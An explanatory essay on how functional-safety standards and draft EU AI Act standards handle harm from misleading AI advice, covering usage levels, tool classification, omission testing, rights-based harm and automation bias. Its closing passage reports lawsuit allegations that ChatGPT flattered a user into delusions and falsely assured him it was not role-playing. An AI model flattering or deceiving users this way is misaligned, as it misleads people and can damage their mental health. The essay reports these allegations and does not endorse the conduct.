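An engineer analysing the hospital's medicines chatbot would probably start with ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI from January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it without changes. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. The hospital's program that blocks wrong doses resembles the second of these, although the chatbot controls no equipment.

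ISO and IEC took the core definitions, including those of harm, hazard and safety function, from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so a safety function still needs some equipment under control. This equipment can be apparatus for "medical or other activities", and TR 5469 adds that it can be a whole system. A hospital could reasonably treat its prescribing system as the equipment, with a prescription on hold as the safe state. These terms are much harder to apply to a parent with a phone and a bottle of painkiller.

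### A method for one step out of three

The three steps for reducing risk are safe design, protective devices and information for users. TR 5469 covers AI used in protective devices or to help develop them, but "makes no provision of methodology" for AI in the other two steps.

TR 5469 has no method for an AI program that helps to design a press with no gap wide enough for a hand. It also has no method for a chatbot that replaces the press's manual, because the chatbot's output is information for the user. If an operator asks how to clear a jam and the chatbot leaves out the instruction to switch off the power first, the operator could reach in and lose a finger. Functional safety exists to prevent this kind of physical injury from industrial machines.

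The limit is sensible because other standards deal with manuals and warning signs. But a chatbot writes new instructions for every question, so an editor can't check them all before anyone uses them, as they can with a printed manual. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by having the chatbot display only approved passages from the manual, though it might still pick the wrong passage.

### Usage levels and technology classes

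TR 5469 suggests classifying each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. The examples below are illustrative, but those for levels A2, C and D are based on hints in TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A camera model that stops a press when it detects a hand |
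| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions automatically | A model that checks the press's brake for wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, where automated decisions by the resulting function are possible | A model that writes code for an automatic shut-off |
| B2 | Used only in development, where such decisions are not possible | A model that helps to design a warning display |
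| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often a shut-off has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so well that it has no effect on it | A scheduling program in a software "sandbox" |

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. Engineers can develop and review class I AI using existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover what the standards don't. For class III, nobody knows of suitable methods.

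A simple formula whose numbers an engineer has set by hand can be class I. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to be class II or III, even if the ordinary software libraries they run on are class I. A large language model is a deep learning model with billions of learned numbers, so it is very unlikely to be class I.

A developer's options depend on both the class and the level. Existing methods are enough for class I at any level, and for any class at level D. At the other levels, class II needs additional requirements, and class III had no adequate set of methods when ISO and IEC published the report. Only models at level D may keep learning while in use.

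For class II, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. Developers choose the properties they want at each stage, find methods that support them, and set criteria for accepting the results. For the hospital's chatbot, they might require that the data include doses for children, that rewording a question doesn't change the dose, and that the chatbot never gives a dose without its unit. These requirements are useful, and engineers can test them. TR 5469 also lists difficulties, including the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage. Both are much worse for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

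### An adviser in the control room

The fuel tank in the process industry example, with its alarm and automatic shut-off, shows how much depends on the usage level.

Suppose the company adds an AI adviser that shows the operator how much more fuel the tank can take and what each alarm means. The adviser is not connected to the pump or the shut-off. If it sometimes overstates the free space, operators will start transfers that are too large. If it also labels real alarms as false and the operator always believes it, the alarm gives no protection.

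| Situation | Potential overflows a year | Share the operator misses | Share the shut-off misses | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 20,000 years |
| Adviser overstates the free space | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 4,000 years |
| Adviser also dismisses every alarm | 0.5 | All | 1 in 200 | 400 years |

The shut-off works equally well in all three cases, so a developer could argue that the adviser belongs at level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes a similar argument for a system that shows operators predictions of how hydrogen will spread. It puts the system at level D because an independent emergency shutdown, using conventional logic, performs the safety function.

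Level C seems more accurate for the tank adviser. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system, which is how often that system has to act. The adviser does this when it overstates the free space. The hydrogen system could also affect the demand rate, since it is meant to change what operators notice and presumably what they do. Separating the software from the shutdown doesn't prevent this, because the software affects the demand rate through what people do.

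Level A2 could also be argued for. The company relies on the operator's response to the alarm to prevent nine overflows in ten, and TR 5469 counts non-technical measures as part of functional safety. An adviser that tells the operator whether to believe the alarm therefore directly influences a protective measure. The operator still makes the decision, so level A1 doesn't apply. But if operators nearly always follow the adviser, their ability to refuse makes little practical difference. For this reason, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E treats a display that requires immediate action much like software that acts by itself.

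A developer would have a strong incentive to choose level D. If the adviser uses a class III model, existing methods are enough at level D, but there is no known way to show that the adviser is safe at level A2 or C.

ISO and IEC did consider systems that advise people. TR 5469 suggests that a person supervising an AI system could use a simulation to see what different decisions would lead to, and it puts this simulation at usage level C or D. It also warns that human supervision can add risk. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice, and the driver, who doesn't know about the ice, takes over. The car drives correctly but misleads the driver by not explaining why it is going slowly. TR 5469 therefore recognises the danger of misleading people, but its usage levels are a poor guide to how serious that danger is.

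### What the critics object to

German safety specialists André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticised a draft of TR 5469 in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a body that represents occupational safety in standards work. They objected that the draft's usage levels ignore the actual risk of the system and its application. An AI model that stops a conveyor belt and one that shuts down a chlorine plant could both be at level A1.

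Where engineers have set a safety integrity level, it already reflects how bad an accident would be, so the usage level doesn't have to. But they may never set one for an adviser at level D, because they have already decided that the adviser has no effect on safety.

KAN's other objection is that the technology classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, even though the report exists because those standards do not address AI. Because the features of the technology play no part, the same neural network could move from class III to class II unchanged if someone invented a better test. This makes sense if the class is meant to show what evidence is available, but the class does not measure how dangerous the model is.

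Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (published in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal), argues that TR 5469 assumes the wrong structure for some AI systems. He reads it as describing an "oracle", a store of knowledge that another program consults to make a prediction. His counterexample is a NASA research aircraft, a modified F-15, in which a neural network helped to control the flight. The network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces and took the aircraft's response as its next input, rather than answering questions.

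The wording that Ladkin quotes differs from the published report, which includes a definition of "AI model" that he found missing. The published text also states that its diagram doesn't show feedback loops for AI that is closely tied into decisions. This answers the complaint about the diagram but doesn't provide a method for such loops. Control-room advisers need such a method too, because their advice changes what the operator does, and the operator's actions change the data the adviser receives next.

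Ladkin explicitly excludes language models from his argument, but his oracle fits a chatbot much better than it fits an aircraft controller. He accepts that an oracle's answers may be part of a causal chain leading to a hazard. He thinks it is enough, when assessing the danger, to know which questions the model will get from the rest of the system and whether it answers them accurately. A hospital could list the questions a model would get about medicines, but the developer of a public chatbot could not list the questions it would get.

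Even with a list, accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. The medicines app's answer was accurate, but it could still cause a double dose because it didn't mention that cold remedies contain the same drug. Ladkin also considers traceability useful, meaning that the model can show a chain of reasoning that justifies its answer. This would help a careful reader, but in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors mostly abandoned correct answers when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. A convincing trace could therefore make a wrong answer more dangerous.

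### The planned successor

ISO and IEC intend to follow TR 5469 with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. They first planned a single document but deleted that project in May 2024, and the work is now split into requirements (part 1), guidance (part 2) and examples (part 3). According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen study still described the specification as a committee draft in October.

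The most important change is that developers will have requirements to meet. An assessor could then tell a developer that a class II model has failed, instead of only recommending more tests. However, Ladkin notes that courts and other outside organisations treat even informative documents as evidence of good practice.

The subject matter changes less. According to the scope DIN gives for part 1, the specification covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, but now includes AI tools that help verify safety functions as well as those that help design and develop them. This includes a language model that reviews test results or looks for gaps in an engineer's work. The guidance will also cover how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. For example, an attacker who altered the hospital's table of maximum doses could make the dose check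 approve a dangerous answer.

All three uses still involve a safety function, so the chatbot that replaces a press manual seems likely to remain outside the scope of the series. The control-room adviser is more likely to be covered. The AI and functional safety committees are writing the series together, and BSI describes part 3 as a set of examples of application. A worked example of an adviser would help a lot in deciding whether it belongs at level A2, C or D.

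### The third edition of IEC 61508

When Steimers and Bömer wrote their criticism, there were no plans for the third edition of IEC 61508 to address AI. IEC (2026) now lists a clarification of the scope for AI among the main changes to part 1, but the edition mostly refers developers to other documents for guidance.

IEC's 2025 voting draft uses software classes that correspond to those in TR 5469. The standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The same clause doesn't extend the standard to class III algorithms, but a note allows safety integrity levels (SILs) for the hardware that runs them. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer with a class III chatbot on it, and buyers might easily mistake the rating for a claim about the chatbot's answers.

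This makes the circular definition in TR 5469 more of a problem. Class I is whatever engineers can develop under existing standards, and the new edition of IEC 61508, the main existing standard, applies to class I. An engineer must therefore know whether the standard's methods work for a model before determining whether the standard covers it. The treatment of class II also depends on a specification that was still in draft in 2026.

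The new edition of IEC 61508 probably keeps the same definitions of harm and hazard. IEC's list of changes in the 2025 draft of part 4, which contains the definitions, includes new terms for AI classes, software tools and diagnostic functions, but doesn't mention harm or hazard. A change could still have gone unlisted, as happened when ISO/IEC Guide 51 removed "physical" from its definition of harm without specifically listing the change. The new edition follows that version of the guide, so its drafters had a reason to drop the word too. Dropping it would strengthen the case for counting depression as harm.

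The draft's scope is a further obstacle. It covers the use of safety-related systems to reduce risk, but excludes hazards that arise from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock. The exclusion was evidently meant for physical dangers, but a developer could argue that it also applies when the danger comes from a sentence on a screen. The best answer is that an alarm display can be part of a safety-related system, in which case a wrong message is a failure of the safety function. The IEC draft of part 3, on software, classifies human-computer interface functions as safety-related software when they form part of such a system. This answer works for the tank's alarm display but not for the chatbot that replaces the manual.

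The draft of the new edition pays more attention to people and requires a safety strategy to consider how they influence functional safety. IEC defines human error as a "discrepancy between the human action taken or omitted, and the intended or required". By this definition, an operator who ignores a real alarm because of the adviser's wrong advice has made a human error. It would be more useful to record the wrong advice as the cause of that error, because the developer can then address it. An analyst who records only the operator's error might recommend more training for the operator.

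### When an AI tool leaves out a hazard

Functional safety handles misleading output best when the person misled is an engineer. Suppose a team asks a language model to draft the hazard analysis for a power press. The draft is long and sensible, but it doesn't mention that an operator can reach around the side of the light curtain, so nobody writes a requirement for a side guard. The tests check the press against its written requirements, so they pass, and a year later an operator loses a finger.

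The engineers' false belief that the list was complete is part of the causal chain. But unlike the parent with a phone, the engineers are trained, they follow a procedure, and other people check their work. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 already have rules for software tools that mislead their users.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 divides development tools into three classes.

| Class | What the tool can do | Typical example |
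|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Text editor, or a requirements tool that generates no code |
| T2 | It supports testing or verification, and its errors can hide a defect but cannot create one in the code | Program that measures test coverage |
| T3 | Its output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Compiler |

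Developers must assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those tools could fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification. The requirements for T1 tools are much lighter.

The language model that drafted the press analysis could fit any of these classes. It is closest to the examples for T1, because it only helped to write a document. It also fits the wording of T3, because the hazard analysis determines the requirements and the requirements determine the code. But on that reading, most requirements tools would also be T3, which contradicts the examples. If the team had written its own list and asked the model to look for gaps, the model would be more like a T2 tool, which can fail to reveal a defect. T2 describes the danger best, because the missing side guard is a defect that the model failed to reveal. T1 is the most convenient class for the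 developer and would leave the model almost unexamined.

The third edition may reduce this problem. According to IEC (2026), Annex H of part 3 has new requirements for development tools. The contents of the 2025 draft include a step for classifying a tool "in the usage context". A team could then treat the same language model differently depending on whether it corrects spelling or lists hazards.

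TR 5469 is less helpful here. It puts AI tools used only in development at level B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, and at B2 if it can't. A light curtain that stops the press automatically suggests B1, while a warning lamp that leaves the decision to the operator suggests B2. Yet a hazard missing from the analysis could be equally dangerous in both cases. The hazard analysis also comes before anyone has decided to build a protective system, so it isn't certain that either level applies.

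ISO 26262 asks two questions about a tool. Tool impact concerns whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it couldn't, the impact is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection concerns how confident the developer is of preventing or catching the tool's errors, from TD1 for high confidence to TD3 for low. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

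| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 does not need to be qualified, meaning shown to be suitable for its task. TCL3 requires the most confidence in the tool itself.

If the language model drafts a hazard analysis for a car's brakes, its impact is clearly TI2. The detection rating is harder to choose, and it depends on how people check the draft. A reviewer who reads each entry has a good chance of noticing a wrong one, such as an incorrect controllability rating like those in the SAFARI benchmark. If the draft omits a hazard, however, the reviewer has no entry to check. A team that only reviews the draft should therefore choose TD3 for omissions, which gives TCL3, even if TD1 would be reasonable for wrong ratings.

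A company could avoid the tool rules in ISO 26262 by saying that its engineers examine every draft, because the rules apply only when a required task relies on the tool and nobody examines or verifies the relevant output. That would satisfy the wording, but reading a list is a poor way to verify that it is complete.

### Testing for omissions

Developers can still use a tool rated TCL3 if they qualify it. ISO 26262 lets them do this through experience from earlier use, an evaluation of the supplier's development process, validation, or evidence that the supplier followed a safety standard. For a commercial language model, validation is the most realistic choice, because the car maker usually can't inspect the development process and the model may have changed since earlier projects.

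To validate the model, engineers could give it systems with known hazards and count how many it misses. Even a fairly low miss rate would matter. Suppose a complete analysis lists 40 hazards and the model has a 5% chance of missing each one. It would miss two on average, and the draft would be complete only 13% of the time. If reviewers found half of the missing hazards, the final list would still be complete only 36% of the time.

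Showing that the model is much better than this would take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than one hazard in 1,000, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 known hazards and see no misses. The test cases would also have to be new to the model. A published analysis of a power press may well be in its training data, so a perfect score on it would be weak evidence that the model can find the hazards of a new machine.

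A more practical option is for the team to list the hazards before anyone looks at the model's draft, then compare the two lists to reveal omissions. Suppose the team finds 30 hazards, the model finds 28, and 24 are on both lists, which makes 34 different hazards. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is 30 × 28 ÷ 24, or 35, so about one hazard is probably still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

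The estimate is likely to be too low, because the model learned from the same textbooks and accident reports as the engineers, so both will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. A second language model has the same weakness. The draft of IEC 61508 partly reflects this problem by distinguishing direct verification of a tool's output, which relies on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which can rely on one. An engineer can check the output directly by watching operators clear jams on a similar press, which doesn't depend on the textbooks either.

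The order of work also matters, because a team that reads the model's list first may stop looking once the list seems complete. If the team has already written its own list, it has little to lose by adding the four hazards that only the model found. Used this way, the model could make the press safer even if it often misses hazards, as long as nobody shortens the team's own analysis to save time.

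## What the European AI Act drafts do with harm and hazard

TR 5469 and IEC 61508 both start from a safety function, which makes them awkward to apply to software that only gives advice. European committees are writing different standards for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. These standards start from the AI system and the people it affects, so they apply even when the system controls no physical equipment.

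The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of Article 9. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

A system can be high-risk in two ways (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). It may be a product covered by certain EU product safety laws or a safety component of such a product. It may also serve a sensitive purpose such as education, asylum or criminal justice. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The hospital's medicines chatbot could qualify through medical device law. A general chatbot on a parent's phone doesn't obviously qualify, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose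 models.

The draft standard for this risk management is prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It follows product safety principles and excludes risks to the organisation itself, so a provider can't use it to weigh injuries against bad publicity. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

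### A new definition of harm

The draft takes its definitions of hazard and hazardous situation from ISO/IEC Guide 51, adding only notes on cyber threats to the definition of hazard. It changes the definition of harm much more. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a document seller's page with a free sample of the draft, gives the new wording. Harm now means injury to one or more people, damage to their health, or "interference" with fundamental rights. These are the rights that EU law protects, including those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

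An earlier version of the definition appears in the October 2025 text of prEN 18286, a companion standard on quality management. That standard requires a provider's top management to assign responsibility for ensuring that risk management covers rights as well as health and safety.

| Outcome | Guide 51 (2014) | Earlier prEN 18228 wording | prEN 18228 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or damage to health | Harm | Harm | Harm |
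| Interference with fundamental rights | Not mentioned | Harm | Harm |
| Damage to property or the environment | Harm | Harm | Harm only if it can lead to one of the other two |

Suppose a chatbot tells a farmer that a pesticide is harmless to fish, and the farmer rinses a tank into a remote pond, killing the fish there. Their deaths are harm under IEC 61508, but under the May 2026 draft they count only if the pollution can injure someone or interfere with a right. The change may matter less for property, because the Charter protects people's possessions. If a neighbour owned the fish, a lawyer could argue that killing them interfered with the neighbour's right to property.

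### Harm without detriment

The draft defines interference as "impairment of the protection provided", and a note adds that this doesn't require "any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". Reading someone's private file without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing comes of it and they never find out. The draft counts this as harm, whereas Dunne and Kotsonis would call it a wrong without a harm.

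This changes the probability of harm. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant shows a nurse the wrong patient's record once in 10,000 queries, and one in 100 exposed patients suffers as a result, perhaps because a neighbour learns of an illness. An engineer who counts only the suffering gets one harm in a million queries. Under the draft, every exposure can count as an interference, so the probability of harm for the same product is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

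The probability also depends on whether people can avoid or limit the harm, much as car makers rate how well a driver could keep control. The harm from the exposed record is complete once the nurse sees it, so no one can avoid it after that.

Severity therefore has to separate serious interferences from trivial ones. The draft defines it as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard, and notes that it need not be a number. This definition works badly for an interference with no further consequences, unless the interference itself counts as a consequence. The earlier wording in prEN 18286 was more helpful because it listed what providers should consider for rights: the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people affected, whether anyone could remedy it, and whether it affected children or others at particular risk. The May 2026 definition omits this list, though an annex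 covers criteria for accepting interferences.

Some interference with rights is deliberate. If a program that checks benefit claims for fraud has to read claimants' bank records, the probability of interference is 1, and the question is whether the law allows it. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which permit interference under certain conditions. Functional safety has no step for deciding whether an interference meets those conditions, which is not a question of probability or severity.

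### From hazard to harm

The draft puts a "risk scenario" between the hazard and the hazardous situation, apparently where ISO 14971 has a sequence of events. An informational hazard fits this chain well because the scenario can include a person who believes an output and acts on it. Annex A of the draft gives examples, but the free sample ends before it, so the examples below are illustrative and not taken from the annex.

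| | Hazard | Risk scenario | Hazardous situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: physical harm | A chatbot gives ten times the right dose of a painkiller | A parent believes it and measures out the dose | The child is about to swallow it | Liver damage |
| Case 2: other harm to a person | A benefits office's chatbot tells part-time workers that they don't qualify | A claimant believes it and doesn't apply | The deadline is approaching | She loses support that the law entitles her to |
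| Case 3: damage to judgement | A dose checker is right so often that nobody questions it | A pharmacist stops checking doses herself | Patients depend on someone who can no longer spot a wrong dose | None yet |

Case 1 fits easily because the definition of an AI system includes content and recommendations among its outputs, and a hazard doesn't have to come from a malfunction or a vehicle's behaviour. Wrong advice about a car's brake warning light would therefore be a hazard, although the Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval law.

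A provider would also find it hard to exclude the parent by banning medical questions in its terms, because intended purpose depends on advertising as well as instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional. ISO 21448 is narrower on misuse, since it leaves out deliberate "feature abuse".

In case 2, coverage depends on finding a right. The claimant has a good argument, because the Charter recognises entitlements to social security and a public office runs the chatbot. Air Canada's customer, who got wrong information about bereavement fares, has a weaker one. An interference with a right can be economic, but losing money isn't enough by itself. The Charter protects property and calls for a high level of consumer protection, but it would be hard to argue that a wrong fare rule breaches either.

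Misleading output that also discriminates is easier to cover. If a bank's chatbot gave worse advice to customers with foreign names, ordinary discrimination law would bind the bank even though it is a private company. The case of the lonely user with depression can be covered without relying on any right, because the draft, like Guide 51, includes damage to health and does not use the word "physical" to qualify it.

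### Which rights could protect judgement

Case 3 is the hardest because no Charter right simply protects people's ability to judge what is true. Several come close.

| Charter right | What it might cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | A system that secretly exploits a user's fears to change her beliefs | Ordinary mistakes and flattery leave the user free to think otherwise |
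| Freedom of expression and information | A chatbot that hides opposing views or sources | The text protects against interference by public authorities |
| Integrity of the person, including mental integrity | A serious decline in someone's mental capacities | Losing one professional skill is probably not enough |
| Education | A tutoring program that leaves pupils unable to work without it | The right mainly concerns access to education |

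iTeh Standards' sample of the draft notes that only states are legally responsible for protecting some rights. The Charter's wording suggests that freedom of information, which looks like the natural choice here, is one of them. If a ministry's chatbot concealed a critical report, there would be a good case that it had interfered with this right. The case would be weaker against a private company's chatbot, even though far more people may rely on it.

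Lawyers generally regard the inner freedom of thought as absolute, so a provider couldn't justify interfering with it by pointing to some benefit. Courts are therefore likely to keep the threshold for interference high. The chatbot that praises every business plan may well make its user's judgement worse, but it would be hard to argue that it takes away her freedom of thought.

The Charter also does not contain a right to be told the correct date of a medieval treaty. If it gave people a right to accurate answers, the probability of harm would equal the chatbot's error rate. In the earlier calculation, a hospital chatbot gave 100 wrong answers a year, which led to 0.3 injuries. All 100 would count as harms under such a right, including the ones nobody believed. A provider would then have little reason to measure how often people act on errors, although that determines how many patients get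 hurt.

The pharmacist's lost skill is easier to treat as a danger to patients than as an interference with her own rights. A provider could include it in a risk scenario that leads to poisoning, then test whether pharmacists who use the checker still catch planted errors. This approach needs no new right, but it covers a loss of judgement only where somebody's health or rights depend on that judgement.

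The European Parliament raised the same concern before the Act became law. Laux and Ruschemeier quote its warning that people who trust AI over their own judgement miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The explicit warning about automation bias isn't in the Act's final preamble.

### Logs of what the system did

An investigator who wants to trace an injury back to an AI system's answer needs a record of that answer. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) described prEN 18229-1 as a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, CEN and CENELEC had split these subjects into three parts, and part 1 now covers only logging, as Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), shows. The risk management draft, which went out for comment in May,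 still refers to part 1 by its old title.

Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system could present a risk, monitor it after sale, and supervise its operation. If a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would have helped in the bromide case, because the man ate the chemical for three months before he reached hospital, and a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then.

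The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing safety warning could count as an event. But the system can log the omission only if it has some way to determine that a warning was needed, such as a rule that every answer about bromide must mention poisoning.

Traceability in the draft means being able to check from the logs whether the system was working like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer in testing could pass this check even if someone was later poisoned by following the same answer. The draft's examples of events to log include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy and data quality, but not what the user believed or did. However, providers have to choose events based on hazardous situations. If a hospital's supplier has identified unquestioning acceptance of answers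 as a danger, it has a reason to log how often staff accept an answer and how long they look at it first.

Part 2 deals with transparency. For high-risk systems, the Act's transparency requirement is mainly to inform deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. A hospital is a deployer, but the Act's definition excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The parent at home is therefore not owed instructions as a deployer, though the risk analysis must still consider them as a user.

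In February, part 2 was about accuracy and robustness. None of the three parts that Luxembourg listed in July has accuracy in its title, although the list includes only major projects. A standard on accuracy would probably matter more for misleading output than one on logs.

### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that awareness is enough and ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

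The experiments support their doubt. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice made doctors' diagnoses worse even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. A summary by VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the aims of oversight. That would be a better aim, but the wording of Article 14 requires less.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, while many causes of the bias lie with the deployer. A software company can show how confident its program is in each risk score, but it can't give a nurse with twenty patients more time to look at the scores. The Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but it doesn't give them a duty concerning automation bias.

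Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator can't easily show that someone relied too much on an answer without knowing what the right answer was. A regulator can check a medicine dose against a reference table, but there may be no agreed answer for an asylum decision. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias.

Part 3 of the framework, on human oversight, may go further than Article 14. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has one heading for awareness of automation bias and another for testing for it. A useful test would mix wrong answers in with right ones, preferably at the low error rate overseers would meet at work, and count how many of the wrong answers they accept. If the final standard required this, a provider could no longer comply just by adding a paragraph about automation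 bias to the manual.

The contents list also includes overload, reaction time, cases where people can't intervene in time, and a function for moving the system to a safe state. The safe-state function comes directly from functional safety. It suits a system that ranks patients, which could fall back to order of arrival, better than one whose output has already instructed someone to swallow something.

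### The timetable

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the date for sensitive uses to 2 December 2027 and the date for regulated products to 2 August 2028. If the hospital's chatbot counts as a medical device, its provider has until August 2028 to comply.

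The public enquiry on prEN 18228, in which national bodies collect comments, opened on 7 May 2026. It ran until 30 June in Greece, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and until 1 July in Sweden, according to the standards body SIS (2026). DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a later enquiry in Germany, from 11 September to 11 November, on an edition in German and English.

iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, about eight months before the first duties apply. The logging standard should follow two months later. Providers can't use either to show compliance until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal.

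The definition of harm could still change in that time. The quality management draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. CEN and CENELEC revised it, and the Commission announced its listing on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That draft moved quickly after the failed vote, but harder questions about rights remain in the risk management draft.

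### Do rights fit a product safety method?

Critics think the Act treats rights too much like a matter of product safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, warns that the Act may protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law far less than promised.

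A press maker can accept a very small chance of a crushed hand, because no press is perfectly safe. This is a decision about a design before anyone gets hurt, and it doesn't take away an injured operator's claim to compensation. It sounds much worse to tell a job applicant that the discrimination against her was within the tolerable rate, but nobody would say that to the injured operator either. Like the press maker, a provider could reduce accidental discrimination as far as possible and still have to answer to the people it affects.

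The objection is stronger when the interference is deliberate. Someone has to decide whether catching fraud justifies the intrusion of the program that reads bank records. Courts normally make such decisions by asking whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, and they can hear from the people affected. Under the draft, the provider sets its own criteria first. Medical device manufacturers already do this, but they have long experience of what counts as a serious injury.

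By contrast, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the concept of harm can connect legal values to quantified risk. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes scenarios that combine a hazard with exposure, vulnerability and response. For the fraud program, an analyst might ask how often it wrongly flags people with foreign names, how many people it checks, how badly they need the money, and how quickly staff correct mistakes. An engineer could answer most of these questions with data.

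*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* applies the principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which British regulators already use alongside IEC 61508. The principle would at least stop a provider from accepting an interference that it could easily avoid.

*Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's rights agency (FRA), draws on interviews with experts and with providers and deployers of AI in fields such as education, employment and policing. According to ETUC, the report shows that a fundamental rights approach is feasible. Interviews are good evidence that organisations can find and discuss risks to rights, but weaker evidence that two assessors would give the same interference the same severity. A standard needs that consistency for its results to mean much.

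The bodies that check compliance are new to assessing fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that no other standards for this family of EU product laws have to include these rights. The Centre expects this to create new difficulties for those bodies. An inspector can time a press and measure the distance to the light curtain, but has no instrument to measure whether reading someone's bank records is proportionate.

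Both sides should care who writes the rules. The Commission has said that the minutes of the committee responsible can't be released to the general public because of data protection and copyright. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked for more openness. In her opening questions, she had asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with its own specifications. Closed meetings do little damage when a committee is choosing the distance for a light curtain, because anyone can check the result with a stopwatch and a tape measure. A rule about acceptable interference with privacy can't be checked this way, so the people it affects have more reason to want to know who argued for it.

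## Harms no single output causes, and whether the standards should widen

An investigator can trace a wrong painkiller dose or an exposed patient record to the output that caused it. Some harms can't be traced to any single output. A user may slide into a delusion over months of friendly conversation, a doctor may lose a skill by relying on a program that is usually right, and millions of people may pick up the same small error. These are the hardest cases for a hazard analysis, and in 2026 several US states took versions of them to court.

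### Weeks of agreement

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, used ChatGPT for emails and other work for nearly two years without trouble. In his *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI, he alleges that it drew him into delusions in May 2025, although he had no history of mental illness. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that during a conversation about mathematics, ChatGPT told Brooks that he was close to explaining the nature of the universe, and later that he had broken modern cryptography. Brooks tried to check these claims by asking ChatGPT itself whether it was role-playing, and it assured him that it wasn't.

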